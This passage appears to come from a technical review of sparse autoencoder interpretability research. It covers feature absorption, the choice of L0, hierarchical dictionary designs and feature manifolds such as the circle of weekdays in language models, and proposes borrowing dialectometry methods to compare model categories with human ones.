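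These rates are probably too low. They leave out words for which several latents take over together, and words on which the main latent is still weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and changes at the word itself have little effect. First letters are also unusual categories, with exact membership and no members more typical than others, so their absorption rate doesn't show how often a "bird" latent would fail to activate on penguins.

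A researcher could apply the same procedure to birds by training a probe on robins, sparrows and other birds, then testing it on penguins. If the probe classifies penguins as birds but the bird latent doesn't activate, the exception probably comes from the dictionary. Switching off the penguin latent would then show whether the model relies on it for the fact that penguins are birds.

### When L0 is too low or too high

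Raising L0 reduces absorption, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the number of features present in the model's activations on an average input. Nobody knows this number for a language model, so they began with artificial data.

Their smaller data set has five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They started another dictionary from the correct answer and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, but it moved away from that answer, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first.

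This is hedging caused by too few active latents, rather than too few latents overall. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the fifth feature tend to be absent when the others were present, the latents took on a negative amount of it. Most topics rarely occur together, so a low L0 could contaminate nearly every latent. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

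A larger data set has 50 features and a true L0 of 11:

| Dictionary's L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes features, and those for common features are worst |
| 11 | all 50 features recovered |
| 18 | some latents mix features, but many are correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had incorrect features but a squared error of only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 true features limited to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, some small change to the correct dictionary always reduces the error, so training moves away from the correct features wherever it starts.

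Starting training with too low an L0 can also cause errors that remain after the L0 is corrected. When the L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11, many latents stayed wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 gave a dictionary with the correct features.

### Why reconstruction curves can't pick the granularity

Researchers often compare dictionaries by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with lower error at the same L0. This can go wrong, as the errors of 2.73 and 4.88 show, and a smaller example explains why.

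Suppose again that half of the texts about birds mention a nest, and that the model has separate features for "bird" and "nest". A text about birds then contains 1.5 features on average. If L0 is 1, a dictionary with a latent for each feature has to omit one of them whenever a text contains both, so its average squared error is 0.5. A dictionary with one latent for birds without nests and another for birds with nests has no error. Anyone who compared the two dictionaries at that L0 would choose the second and conclude that the model divides birds by whether they have nests.

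Raising L0 to 1.5 gives both dictionaries zero error, so comparing their errors no longer separates them. The second would still look better on a plot of error against L0, because it reaches zero error with fewer active latents. The same happens with absorption, where the dictionary whose bird latent doesn't activate on penguins needs 0.25 active latents on average and the one that follows the model's features needs 0.30. The dictionary with the wrong categories can therefore score better whether researchers compare errors at a fixed L0 or L0 at a fixed error.

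Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different test, based on how similar the latents' directions are to one another. If many latents take on parts of the same features, their directions become more alike. For M latents with directions **d**ᵢ, the average similarity, ignoring signs, is

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\rvert$$

On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. They then trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values, and compared the results with how well classifiers limited to a few latents did on more than 100 tasks. In Llama, the average similarity had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models, the classifiers did best at an L0 of about 200, and the sharp rise in similarity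 began just below that.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using the test to rule out L0 values that are too low, not to find an exact optimum. There may be no single optimum. In layer 12 of Gemma, a dictionary with an L0 of 750 showed signs that the setting was too high for some latents and too low for others. At a given L0, a dictionary could then represent some categories accurately while distorting others.

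An L0 of 200 is much higher than usual. Many public dictionaries have values below 100, and Google recommends a range below 100 for Gemma Scope 2, although those dictionaries describe different models. In the first-letter experiments, the letter latents in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers, which includes layer 5, were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50.

The two results are hard to compare because the letter experiments judged single latents, while the later classifiers could combine several. The experiments and classifiers also used different types of dictionary. But if a correct L0 exists, it is a property of the model and shouldn't depend on the test. Either the best value differs between kinds of feature, or at least one of these tests is a poor guide to it. Until we know which, a comparison with human categories should include results at several values of L0, some of them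 well above 100.

### Why nested categories are unstable

Chanin and colleagues showed that absorption gives a lower sparsity penalty than having a general latent fire on every instance of its concept. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives a more general result about which latents can be in an optimal dictionary together.

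For two latents, the condition works as follows. Take the inputs on which the bird latent is off, and look at the penguin latent's value z on each of them. Subtract the penguin latent's average over all inputs, z̄, and divide by the size of the largest shortfall below that average:

$$u=\frac{z-\bar z}{\lvert\min(z-\bar z)\rvert}$$

The dictionary can be optimal only if −cos θ lies between the smallest and largest of these values of u, where θ is the angle between the two latents' directions.

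If the penguin latent has a value of 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.05. An input without penguins gives u = −0.05/0.05 = −1, and one with penguins gives u = 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the two latents were independent, the penguin latent would sometimes be on while the bird latent was off, so u would range from −1 to 19, which allows any angle. But if the penguin latent is on only when the bird latent is, u is always −1 when the bird latent is off. The cosine then has to be 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have both a complete bird latent and a separate penguin latent.

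Dorrell describes two ways a dictionary can satisfy the condition. Splitting gives each kind of bird its own latent and drops the general one. Absorption keeps a latent for penguins and turns the general latent into one for birds other than penguins. In both cases the latents exclude one another, so they form a partition. A dialect tree contains partitions at every level, but a dictionary of this kind keeps only one. With absorption, that partition is uneven because it separates penguins but leaves other birds together.

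So a lack of nested latents isn't evidence that the model lacks nested categories. An optimal dictionary would have no nested latents even if the model represented birds and penguins exactly as people do.

Dorrell checked the condition on a public dictionary for GPT-2 Small. On the kind of text used for training, none of the about 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 frequently active latents violated it. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and the violating pairs tended to be nested. For instance, a latent for French loanwords was active so widely in French text that it was active everywhere a grammatical latent was. Nesting can therefore appear simply because the test text differs from the training text. This is a risk for studies of human categories, which often use lists of single words instead of running text.

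The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets it may not be optimal. Dorrell also derived it for an idealised dictionary that uses the older penalty and always finds the best values for its latents. A real encoder may not find those values.

### When sparsity merges categories

More sparsity can also make a dictionary coarser. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when replacing several specific latents with one general latent lowers the training loss. They call this absorption too, but it is merging, because one latent ends up representing several categories.

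In their model, each kind of bird has a direction **v** + α**r**ᵢ. The part **v** is common to all birds, **r**ᵢ is specific to one kind, and α sets how large the specific part is. Suppose that an input contains k kinds of bird at once. With a latent for each kind, the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is λk. With only a general latent, the penalty is λ, but the dictionary loses the specific parts, which adds an error of α²k. The general latent is cheaper when

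$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For α² = 0.25 and two kinds of bird, the threshold for λ is 0.5. At λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.8 with separate latents and 0.9 with the general latent. At λ = 0.6, it is 1.2 with separate latents and 1.1 with the general latent. If only one kind of bird is present, the general latent never has the lower loss.

This helps reconcile the formula with the first-letter experiments, in which a lower L0 produced more splitting. Each activation in those experiments came from a single word, so a general latent could not reduce the penalty by covering several words at once. Where related things occur in the same activation, a stronger penalty could merge them into one latent. The same change in sparsity might therefore make a dictionary finer in some places and coarser in others.

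Zhang and colleagues compared the two costs directly on artificial data with 30 combinations of settings. In every case the switch came within 15% of the predicted threshold, which mostly confirms the algebra. Training actual dictionaries is a harder test, and the prediction was close in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a general latent alongside latents for the specific parts, an option the formula leaves out.

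The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues planned a test on Pythia-160m, a small open model, using families of words from WordNet. They expected more merging in families with a lower predicted threshold, and in advance they set a correlation of −0.6 or below as the standard for success. The correlation was +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's directions match a family as a whole with how closely they match its individual members. On families not used to develop this measure, the correlation was −0.605 in one layer and −0.914 in another. Testing on new families guards against overfitting, but the support still comes from a revised measure and one small model.

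### An experiment with neither recovery nor merging

These theories describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran an experiment to map when a dictionary recovers known features and when it merges nested ones. A research agenda by Lionel Levine had proposed the experiment as an open problem.

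The artificial data has 256 features in only 64 dimensions, so the features must overlap. The experiment varies the penalty λ, the dictionary size, and the share of features that belong to nested pairs. Recovery means every feature has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Merging means a latent's direction is a mixture of two features' directions, as with the penguin latent after absorption.

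Plascencia trained 200 dictionaries under the exact protocol, covering ten combinations of settings. None recovered all the features and none had a merged latent. Nearly all of the activations' content survived reconstruction, but the latents were usually far from any true feature. These are some of the results when half of the pairs were nested and about six features were present on an average input:

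| Latents | λ | Active latents per input | Features with similarity of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 80 | 2 of 256 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 78 | 15 of 256 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 115 | 23 of 256 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 122 | 0 of 256 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 120 | 34 of 256 |

Training one set of dictionaries for twice as long made almost no difference. Plascencia also trained 3,300 dictionaries with a more common training method, covering all 165 combinations of settings, and again found no recovery and no merging. The share of nested pairs had little effect, but nested features were also rarer, so the design can't isolate the effect of nesting.

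This conflicts with the theory. According to Plascencia, Levine's agenda proves that the best dictionary merges two nested features, yet no merging occurred even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The result also differs from the toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues, in which dictionaries either recovered the features or showed clear absorption. Those experiments had four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, with far fewer present at once than here.

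The table suggests another explanation, which is that L0 was more than ten times too high. The dictionaries used 78 to 122 active latents to describe about six features. A stronger penalty didn't fix this, because it shrank the latents' values without turning more of them off. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, but that matters little when L0 is so far above the number of features. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens to nested features when L0 is close to correct. A better test would repeat it with a type of dictionary that sets L0 directly, at about six. Plascencia lists trying other types of dictionary among the next steps.

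It is also unlikely that most public dictionaries are in this state. In Plascencia's experiment, 23% to 48% of latents were active on an average input, compared with under 0.2% in the GPT-2 dictionary with 24,576 latents. But the experiment and *Sparse but Wrong* both show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still have the wrong features.

### Dictionaries with several levels

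If an ordinary dictionary can't hold "bird" and "penguin" together, one remedy is to change the design so that it can. A Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Training requires the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. If **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the total error is

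$$\sum_{m\in\{m_1,m_2,\dots\}}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\rVert_2^2$$

This discourages absorption. Suppose the bird latent is in the small dictionary and the penguin latent is only in the large one. On a text about penguins, the small dictionary has a squared error of 1 because it leaves out the penguin feature. If the bird latent doesn't fire, the small dictionary leaves out both features and its error rises to 2. With penguins in 5% of texts, absorption adds 0.05 to the average error and reduces the average penalty by 0.05λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1. If both latents are in the same group, absorption no longer adds this error, because every reconstruction that includes one latent also includes the other.

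*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) summarises earlier tests on Gemma-2-2B in which Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption and splitting than other designs, combined independent properties less often, and reconstructed activations about as well. The extra reconstructions make training take more computation. Some latents are still redundant or hard to interpret, and different training runs can produce different latents.

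To find latents that stay useful across runs, Martin-Linares and Ling trained a Matryoshka dictionary with about 65,000 latents and selected the general latents that mattered most for the model's predictions. They then trained a new dictionary, keeping only the encoder directions of the selected latents, and repeated this for seven cycles. The last two selections had only 197 latents in common. The latents may be even less repeatable than this suggests, because each cycle inherited the encoder directions selected in the previous one.

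*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds two levels into the dictionary. Each general latent has a small dictionary of 16 or 64 specific latents attached to it. The dictionary attached to "dog" can add at most one specific latent, such as "corgi", and only when "dog" is active. The second level adds little computing time because the model computes only the attached dictionaries it needs.

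On Gemma 2-2B, this design gave lower reconstruction error than an ordinary dictionary and less absorption in the first-letter test. Part of the lower error may come from using more latents, because a specific latent can be active alongside each of the 32 active general ones.

It also reduced the number of duplicate latents for different languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active latents for each version, on a scale from 0 (the same eight) to 16 (no overlap). The latents for the English and French versions differed by 8.4 on average, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary dictionary. This matters for granularity because a dictionary with separate latents for "bird" and the French *oiseau* would seem to divide birds more finely than the model does.

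The two levels don't always correspond to a category and its members. A latent for marriage had more specific latents for engagement and divorce, and a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area had a more specific one for Stanford. Divorce isn't a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a part of the Bay Area. Such groups reflect topics or places, so a researcher can't assume that they refine a human category the way "penguin" refines "bird".

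*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with the usual test for whether one latent is a subcategory of another. The test checks that the general latent is active whenever the specific one is. A latent for times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", was weakly active on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" passed the test as a subcategory of time. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to be similar to the direction of the specific concept, which they find with a probe.

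Their own design, the tree SAE, assigns each latent a parent in an earlier layer of a tree, and a latent can be active only if its parent is. As in a Matryoshka dictionary, each layer has to reconstruct the activation together with the layers before it. During training, the method regularly takes latents that are never active and moves them to parents whose inputs have a large total error relative to the number of latents those parents already have.

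Cao and colleagues compared several dictionary designs on GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents each. Tree and Matryoshka dictionaries had similarly low absorption and splitting, both lower than in ordinary dictionaries, and the tree had lower reconstruction error than the Matryoshka. Another design, which chooses its active latents one at a time, had the lowest reconstruction error but more absorption and splitting than an ordinary dictionary, so better reconstruction again didn't mean better categories.

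The tree produced more pairs of a general and a specific latent that met both requirements, which is not very surprising, since its training promotes those requirements. The tree also had many latents that were never active, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure. They suggest loosening the rule that a latent can be active only when its parent is.

### Imposing a hierarchy in advance

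The obvious objection to these designs is that they assume the hierarchy that a comparison of categories is supposed to test for. Muchane and colleagues say their architecture "bakes in" a hierarchy. If the dictionary allows "penguin" to be active only when its parent is, then finding the two nested is not evidence that the model nests them. Clustering has the same weakness when it produces a tree from dialects that change gradually and evenly from place to place.

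A tree also allows each latent only one parent. Penguins are both birds and swimmers, and a model could represent both facts, but "penguin" can go under only one of them in the tree. A researcher may want to know whether the model groups penguins with robins or with seals, and in a tree the answer could depend on how the training method assigns parents. Matryoshka dictionaries assume less because they don't assign parents, but the researcher still decides how many latents go into each group.

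Choosing an ordinary dictionary over a tree-structured one replaces one assumption with another, because Dorrell's condition shows that ordinary dictionaries favour categories that exclude one another. If a dictionary's latents are as far from the model's features as they were in Plascencia's experiment, arranging them in levels won't help.

Researchers can test whether a hierarchy is more than an assumption by checking whether it also appears among shuffled words. Zhang and colleagues replaced the members of each word family with words from other families and recalculated their correlations 500 times. No shuffled version gave as strong a result as the real families. Researchers could similarly test whether penguins and robins fit under the same latent in a tree dictionary more closely than randomly chosen words do. They could also train several dictionary designs on the same activations.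 If penguins and robins share a general latent in an ordinary dictionary, a Matryoshka dictionary and a tree, the grouping is less likely to come from any one design's assumptions.

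## Telling separate categories from a continuum

A dictionary represents everything in separate units, even things that may vary continuously. Suppose a model represents temperature as a position along a smooth curve in activation space. A dictionary with ten latents for the curve might have one for freezing weather and one for chilly weather, while a dictionary with forty would divide the same curve into shorter pieces. The number of temperature categories would depend on the dictionary, much as the number of areas on a map of a dialect continuum depends on the analyst.

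Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circles in GPT-2 Small on which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lie in order. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curves for temperature and age in Llama-3.1-8B, a helix for years and a bowl-shaped surface for colours. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes a sphere that corresponds to the positions of stars in the night sky.

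When many latents each cover a small stretch of a manifold, they tile it. To see why training favours tiling, take activations on a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary that uses one latent per input. The table gives the lowest average squared error when the activations are spread evenly around the circle, and when they lie only at seven evenly spaced points, like seven separate weekdays:

| Latents | Even spread | Seven points |
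|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 0 |

If activations fall on seven distinct points, the error reaches zero at seven latents, and adding more doesn't help. If they are spread evenly instead, every added latent lowers the error, so there is no correct number of latents. Real activations scatter around each point, which would make the two cases harder to tell apart.

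### How training divides latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out what this means for a dictionary that has to describe many features at once. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie at right angles. The total loss is then a sum over features, and training has to divide N latents among them so as to minimise

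$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on those inputs. The researchers acknowledge that absorption violates the first assumption.

A discrete feature, which is either present or absent, adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. A second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. The best dictionary of N latents therefore gives one to each of the N most common features. Widening the dictionary adds rarer features in order of frequency, which would explain why latents for some chemical elements appeared only in Templeton's larger dictionary.

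For a continuous feature, the loss can keep falling as latents are added. In the model, the loss with n latents, L(n), is proportional to n^(−β), so a small β means a slow decline over many latents. The i-th most common feature occurs at a rate proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a larger α means that features become rare more quickly.

In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain. This makes the number of latents for feature i proportional to i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β). If β is less than α, γ is greater than 1, and the most common features take a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes. The number of features that receive at least one latent, D(N), then grows more slowly than the dictionary:

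$$D(N)\propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7. A dictionary with a million latents would use about 346,000 of them on the most common feature and cover only about 7,500 features in all. Ten million latents would cover about 37,500 features, only five times as many. If β were 1 instead, a million latents would cover about 250,000 features, and ten million would cover ten times as many.

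A single continuous feature can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which the most common feature was continuous and all the others were discrete. When β was far below α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Someone counting latents would conclude that the model made millions of fine distinctions within one concept and had no concept of many rarer things.

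The total loss falls smoothly with width whether or not latents pile up in this way, so the smooth curves researchers see don't show which case applies. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies of a model's features, which determine α, or the shapes of its manifolds, which determine β.

They tried to estimate α from how often latents are active in two of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2. When they ranked the latents by frequency, the frequencies fell with slopes of 0.74 and 0.57, which they took to mean an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope should be 1 + α, which would make α negative and rule out the pile-up. Neither reading is reliable, because absorption and tiling also change how often latents are active.

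How the loss falls as latents are added depends on the manifold's shape. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along it. Real manifolds may be more like this second case. In GPT-2's circles, for example, the distance from the centre varies with the strength of the activation. Michaud and colleagues consider such variation the strongest argument that real dictionaries avoid the problem.

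They also looked for crowding directly. If thousands of latents shared one curve, many would point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. In Google's dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents did. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one the researchers examined, those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens. This is some evidence against heavy tiling of simple curves, but weaker evidence about surfaces with many dimensions, which have room for many latents that point in quite different directions.

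### Shattering, capture and dilution

A dictionary can represent a manifold without tiling it. For example, a circle lies in a plane, so a small group of latents whose directions span that plane can describe every point on the circle by varying their values. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. They divide tiling into shattering, in which different latents cover different stretches and are rarely active together, and dilution, in which many latents with overlapping stretches cover each point.

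To see when each occurs, they built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, in a space of 128 dimensions. They then trained dictionaries with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 of them to be active on each input. The dictionaries went through three regimes:

| Latents allowed to be active | Regime | How the dictionary describes a shape |
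|---|---|---|
| fewest | shattering | separate latents for separate parts |
| intermediate | capture | one small group for the whole shape |
| most | dilution | many redundant latents for each part |

Dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four active latents, the number of shapes in each input, and did worse with fewer or more. A researcher who chose a sparser dictionary because its latents were easier to interpret could therefore find what look like sharp categories in a shape that has none.

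Bhalla and colleagues then trained dictionaries of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the manifold the group could reproduce. This amount kept rising until the group had far more latents than the manifold has dimensions, which indicates dilution. The number of latents matched neither the number of human categories nor the number of dimensions.

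Interpreting latents one at a time can make a continuum look like separate categories, as it does with years. In most of the dictionaries, some latents responded to the last digit of the year, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who named each latent separately would report a category such as "years ending in 7", which cuts across every historical period, and would miss that the latents together give a position on one continuous curve.

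The design of the dictionary also affects where the borders fall. Bhalla and colleagues took points from the space around the weekdays and coloured each by its most active latent. One design divided the space by angle, and another divided it along straight lines. Clustering algorithms have similar biases when they divide a dialect map.

Latents divide some ordered concepts more neatly than others. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, more than two thirds of the top latents for how deeply text is nested inside brackets were selective, including one for text outside any brackets and others that peaked at particular depths. The latents for the size of numbers responded erratically and formed no orderly series, even though simple classifiers could read the size from the model's activations. Erratic latents are therefore not evidence that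 the model's own representation is disordered.

### Recovering a curve from its latents

If one curve is spread over many latents, a researcher needs a way to put them back together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, which is how they found the circles in GPT-2. But latents at opposite ends of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used patterns of joint activity. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted a formula from physics, the Ising model, for the probability of each overall pattern:

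$$p(\mathbf{s})\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. Within a group, Jᵢⱼ is mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. Either sign is evidence that two latents are connected. For example, a latent for cold weather and one for hot weather may exclude each other because they describe the same quantity.

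On the artificial data, groups of latents with strong connections matched the true shapes. In Llama, the method found groups for colour, temperature and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The researchers also compared five ways of measuring the connection between latents, in a small test that used only nine latents, the top three for each of three known manifolds. The Ising values and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the manifolds, but similarity of direction did not.

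Shi and colleagues point out that the usual interpretation of the Ising values is theoretically justified only if every pattern of active latents is possible, but some dictionaries always activate a fixed number of latents. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call the method a workaround until someone designs dictionaries to find manifolds directly.

### Whether the circles are really continuous quantities

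Even a clear circle may consist of separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its space splits it into two independent parts or into two parts that are never present together. A feature for location could split into independent parts for latitude and longitude, and a feature for dog breeds could split into a direction for each breed, with no two present together. Real data rarely split exactly, so the researchers scored how close each group of latents came to splitting. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th as candidates for irreducible features.

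They also tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has clean circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

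Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a different explanation for the circle of months. They trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Each month's name was either present or absent, so the data contained no continuous quantity, but the months still formed a circle in calendar order. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and a network with limited space can save some by giving similar directions to words that occur together. In networks with more space, the months' directions were at right angles to each other and the circle disappeared.

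Prieto and colleagues contrast this with a network trained to give the direction of one American city from another. All pairs of cities occurred together equally often, so correlations couldn't produce a map, but the network still learned one. A simple classifier fitted to some of the cities could place the rest almost perfectly. Keeping only the two map coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those coordinates lowered it to 22%. The network evidently represents position as a quantity.

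The contrast suggests checking whether words that lie close together on a circle also occur together in text. If they don't, the model has probably learned a quantity. If they do, as with months, it may have learned either a quantity or a set of correlated features, and Shi and colleagues regard the question as open for language models. A dictionary with twelve latents has the right number if the months are twelve correlated features, but it matches the calendar only by coincidence if they are points on a continuous circle of time.

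### Signs of a real border

One sign of a border between two categories is that few activations lie between the two groups. This is only evidence of a border if the inputs include intermediate cases. Seven weekday names will leave gaps on a circle even if the model represents the week as a continuum, because no name falls between Monday and Tuesday. For temperature, a researcher could use every degree. For robins and penguins, the inputs could include puffins, which swim underwater like penguins but can also fly.

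Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for activations between the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. They began with the time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They found these shifts too, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted for a train by less than a minute and a half. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle of weekdays changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that circle.

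Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" didn't fill the gap either. As a sentence became less certain, its activation moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle rather than around the circle towards the other day. Averaging the activations of many such sentences could produce a point between Monday and Tuesday even though hardly any individual activations lie there. Researchers should therefore plot individual activations before concluding from averages that a concept is continuous.

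In ordinary text, differences in context can hide the gaps between categories. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday were scattered almost as widely as the distance between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues then made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven. This removed the effect of the preceding text, and the activations fell into seven distinct clusters. A comparison of robins with penguins should therefore also put both words into the same sentences.

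A second sign of separate categories is that the borders between them stay the same across resampled texts, random seeds and types of dictionary, although a biased method can also produce stable borders. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly between dictionaries, but that each dictionary's latents together placed points on a known manifold in similar positions. If the borders move but the overall shape stays the same, the borders probably come from the dictionary.

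The third sign is a jump in behaviour as the activation moves smoothly from one group to the other. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the activation moved along a curve fitted through the weekdays, probability shifted smoothly from one day to the next. When it moved in a straight line between distant days, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The same pattern appeared for months, letters and ages.

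That result is weak evidence for a continuum, because layer 28 is so close to the output that a blend of "Monday" and "Tuesday" there passes almost directly into a blend of the two answers, whether or not the model has any concept in between. Gupta and colleagues therefore moved the activation in layer 2, leaving more layers to process it. The output then changed in steps, slowly near each weekday and quickly between them. They also measured how strongly a tiny change in layer 2 affects layer 28, and found that the effect dips at each of the seven weekdays. This is what we would expect if the model treats the days as separate states.

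An answer can also jump when the representation changes evenly, because models turn scores into probabilities with a function that exaggerates differences near the middle. Suppose "penguin" and "robin" are the only two answers, and the score for "penguin" minus the score for "robin" rises steadily from −10 to 10 along a path. The probability of "penguin" then goes from 12% to 88% within the middle fifth of the path, although nothing inside the model changes faster there. Measuring the activations in later layers as well is therefore safer. Gupta and colleagues did this and found that the steps were already present inside the network and became sharper from layer to layer. Part of the effect on the output came from the weekday names themselves, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words.

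The days of the week are an easy case, because people also treat them as seven separate things. Gupta and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. They also note that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations a model normally produces. When Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama at layer 19, the colour names it predicted changed smoothly, but nobody has yet repeated the early-layer test for colour. A smooth gradient in that test wouldn't by itself be a mismatch with people, whose colour names also have blurred borders. Researchers could still check whether the model's responses change fastest at the shades where speakers switch from one name to another.

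## Comparing the two sets of categories step by step

Dialectometrists put survey answers in a table, use it to calculate linguistic distances between villages, group the villages by those distances, and compare the groups with the regions that speakers name. Researchers can apply the same steps to a model, using items such as "robin" and "cod" in place of villages and the latents of a dictionary in place of survey questions.

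Researchers have tried parts of this. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded which latents were active on the everyday items that Shani and colleagues collected, grouped the items by how much their latents overlapped, and compared the groups with the human categories. In *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024) grouped companies by the latents active on their annual reports and compared the groups with official industry codes. Dialectologists have in turn borrowed from AI. *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (2024) uses a speech model's internal representations to measure distances between local varieties.

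No published study seems to combine these steps with Goebl's weighting, resampling, and separate measures of splitting and merging. The procedure below combines known methods, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Dialect survey | Model |
|---|---|
| village | item, such as "robin" |
| question | latent |
| answer | whether the latent is active on the item |
| visit by a fieldworker | sentence that contains the item |
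| rules for sorting answers into types | width and L0 of the dictionary |
| regions that speakers name | reference categories |
| position on the map | none |

The last row matters because dialectologists use the map to check their measurements. In *Toward a Dialectological Yardstick*, Nerbonne and Kleiweg point out that there are many reasonable ways to measure the distance between dialects, and that these can give different results. They prefer measures that tend to show the most similar speech in places that are near each other.

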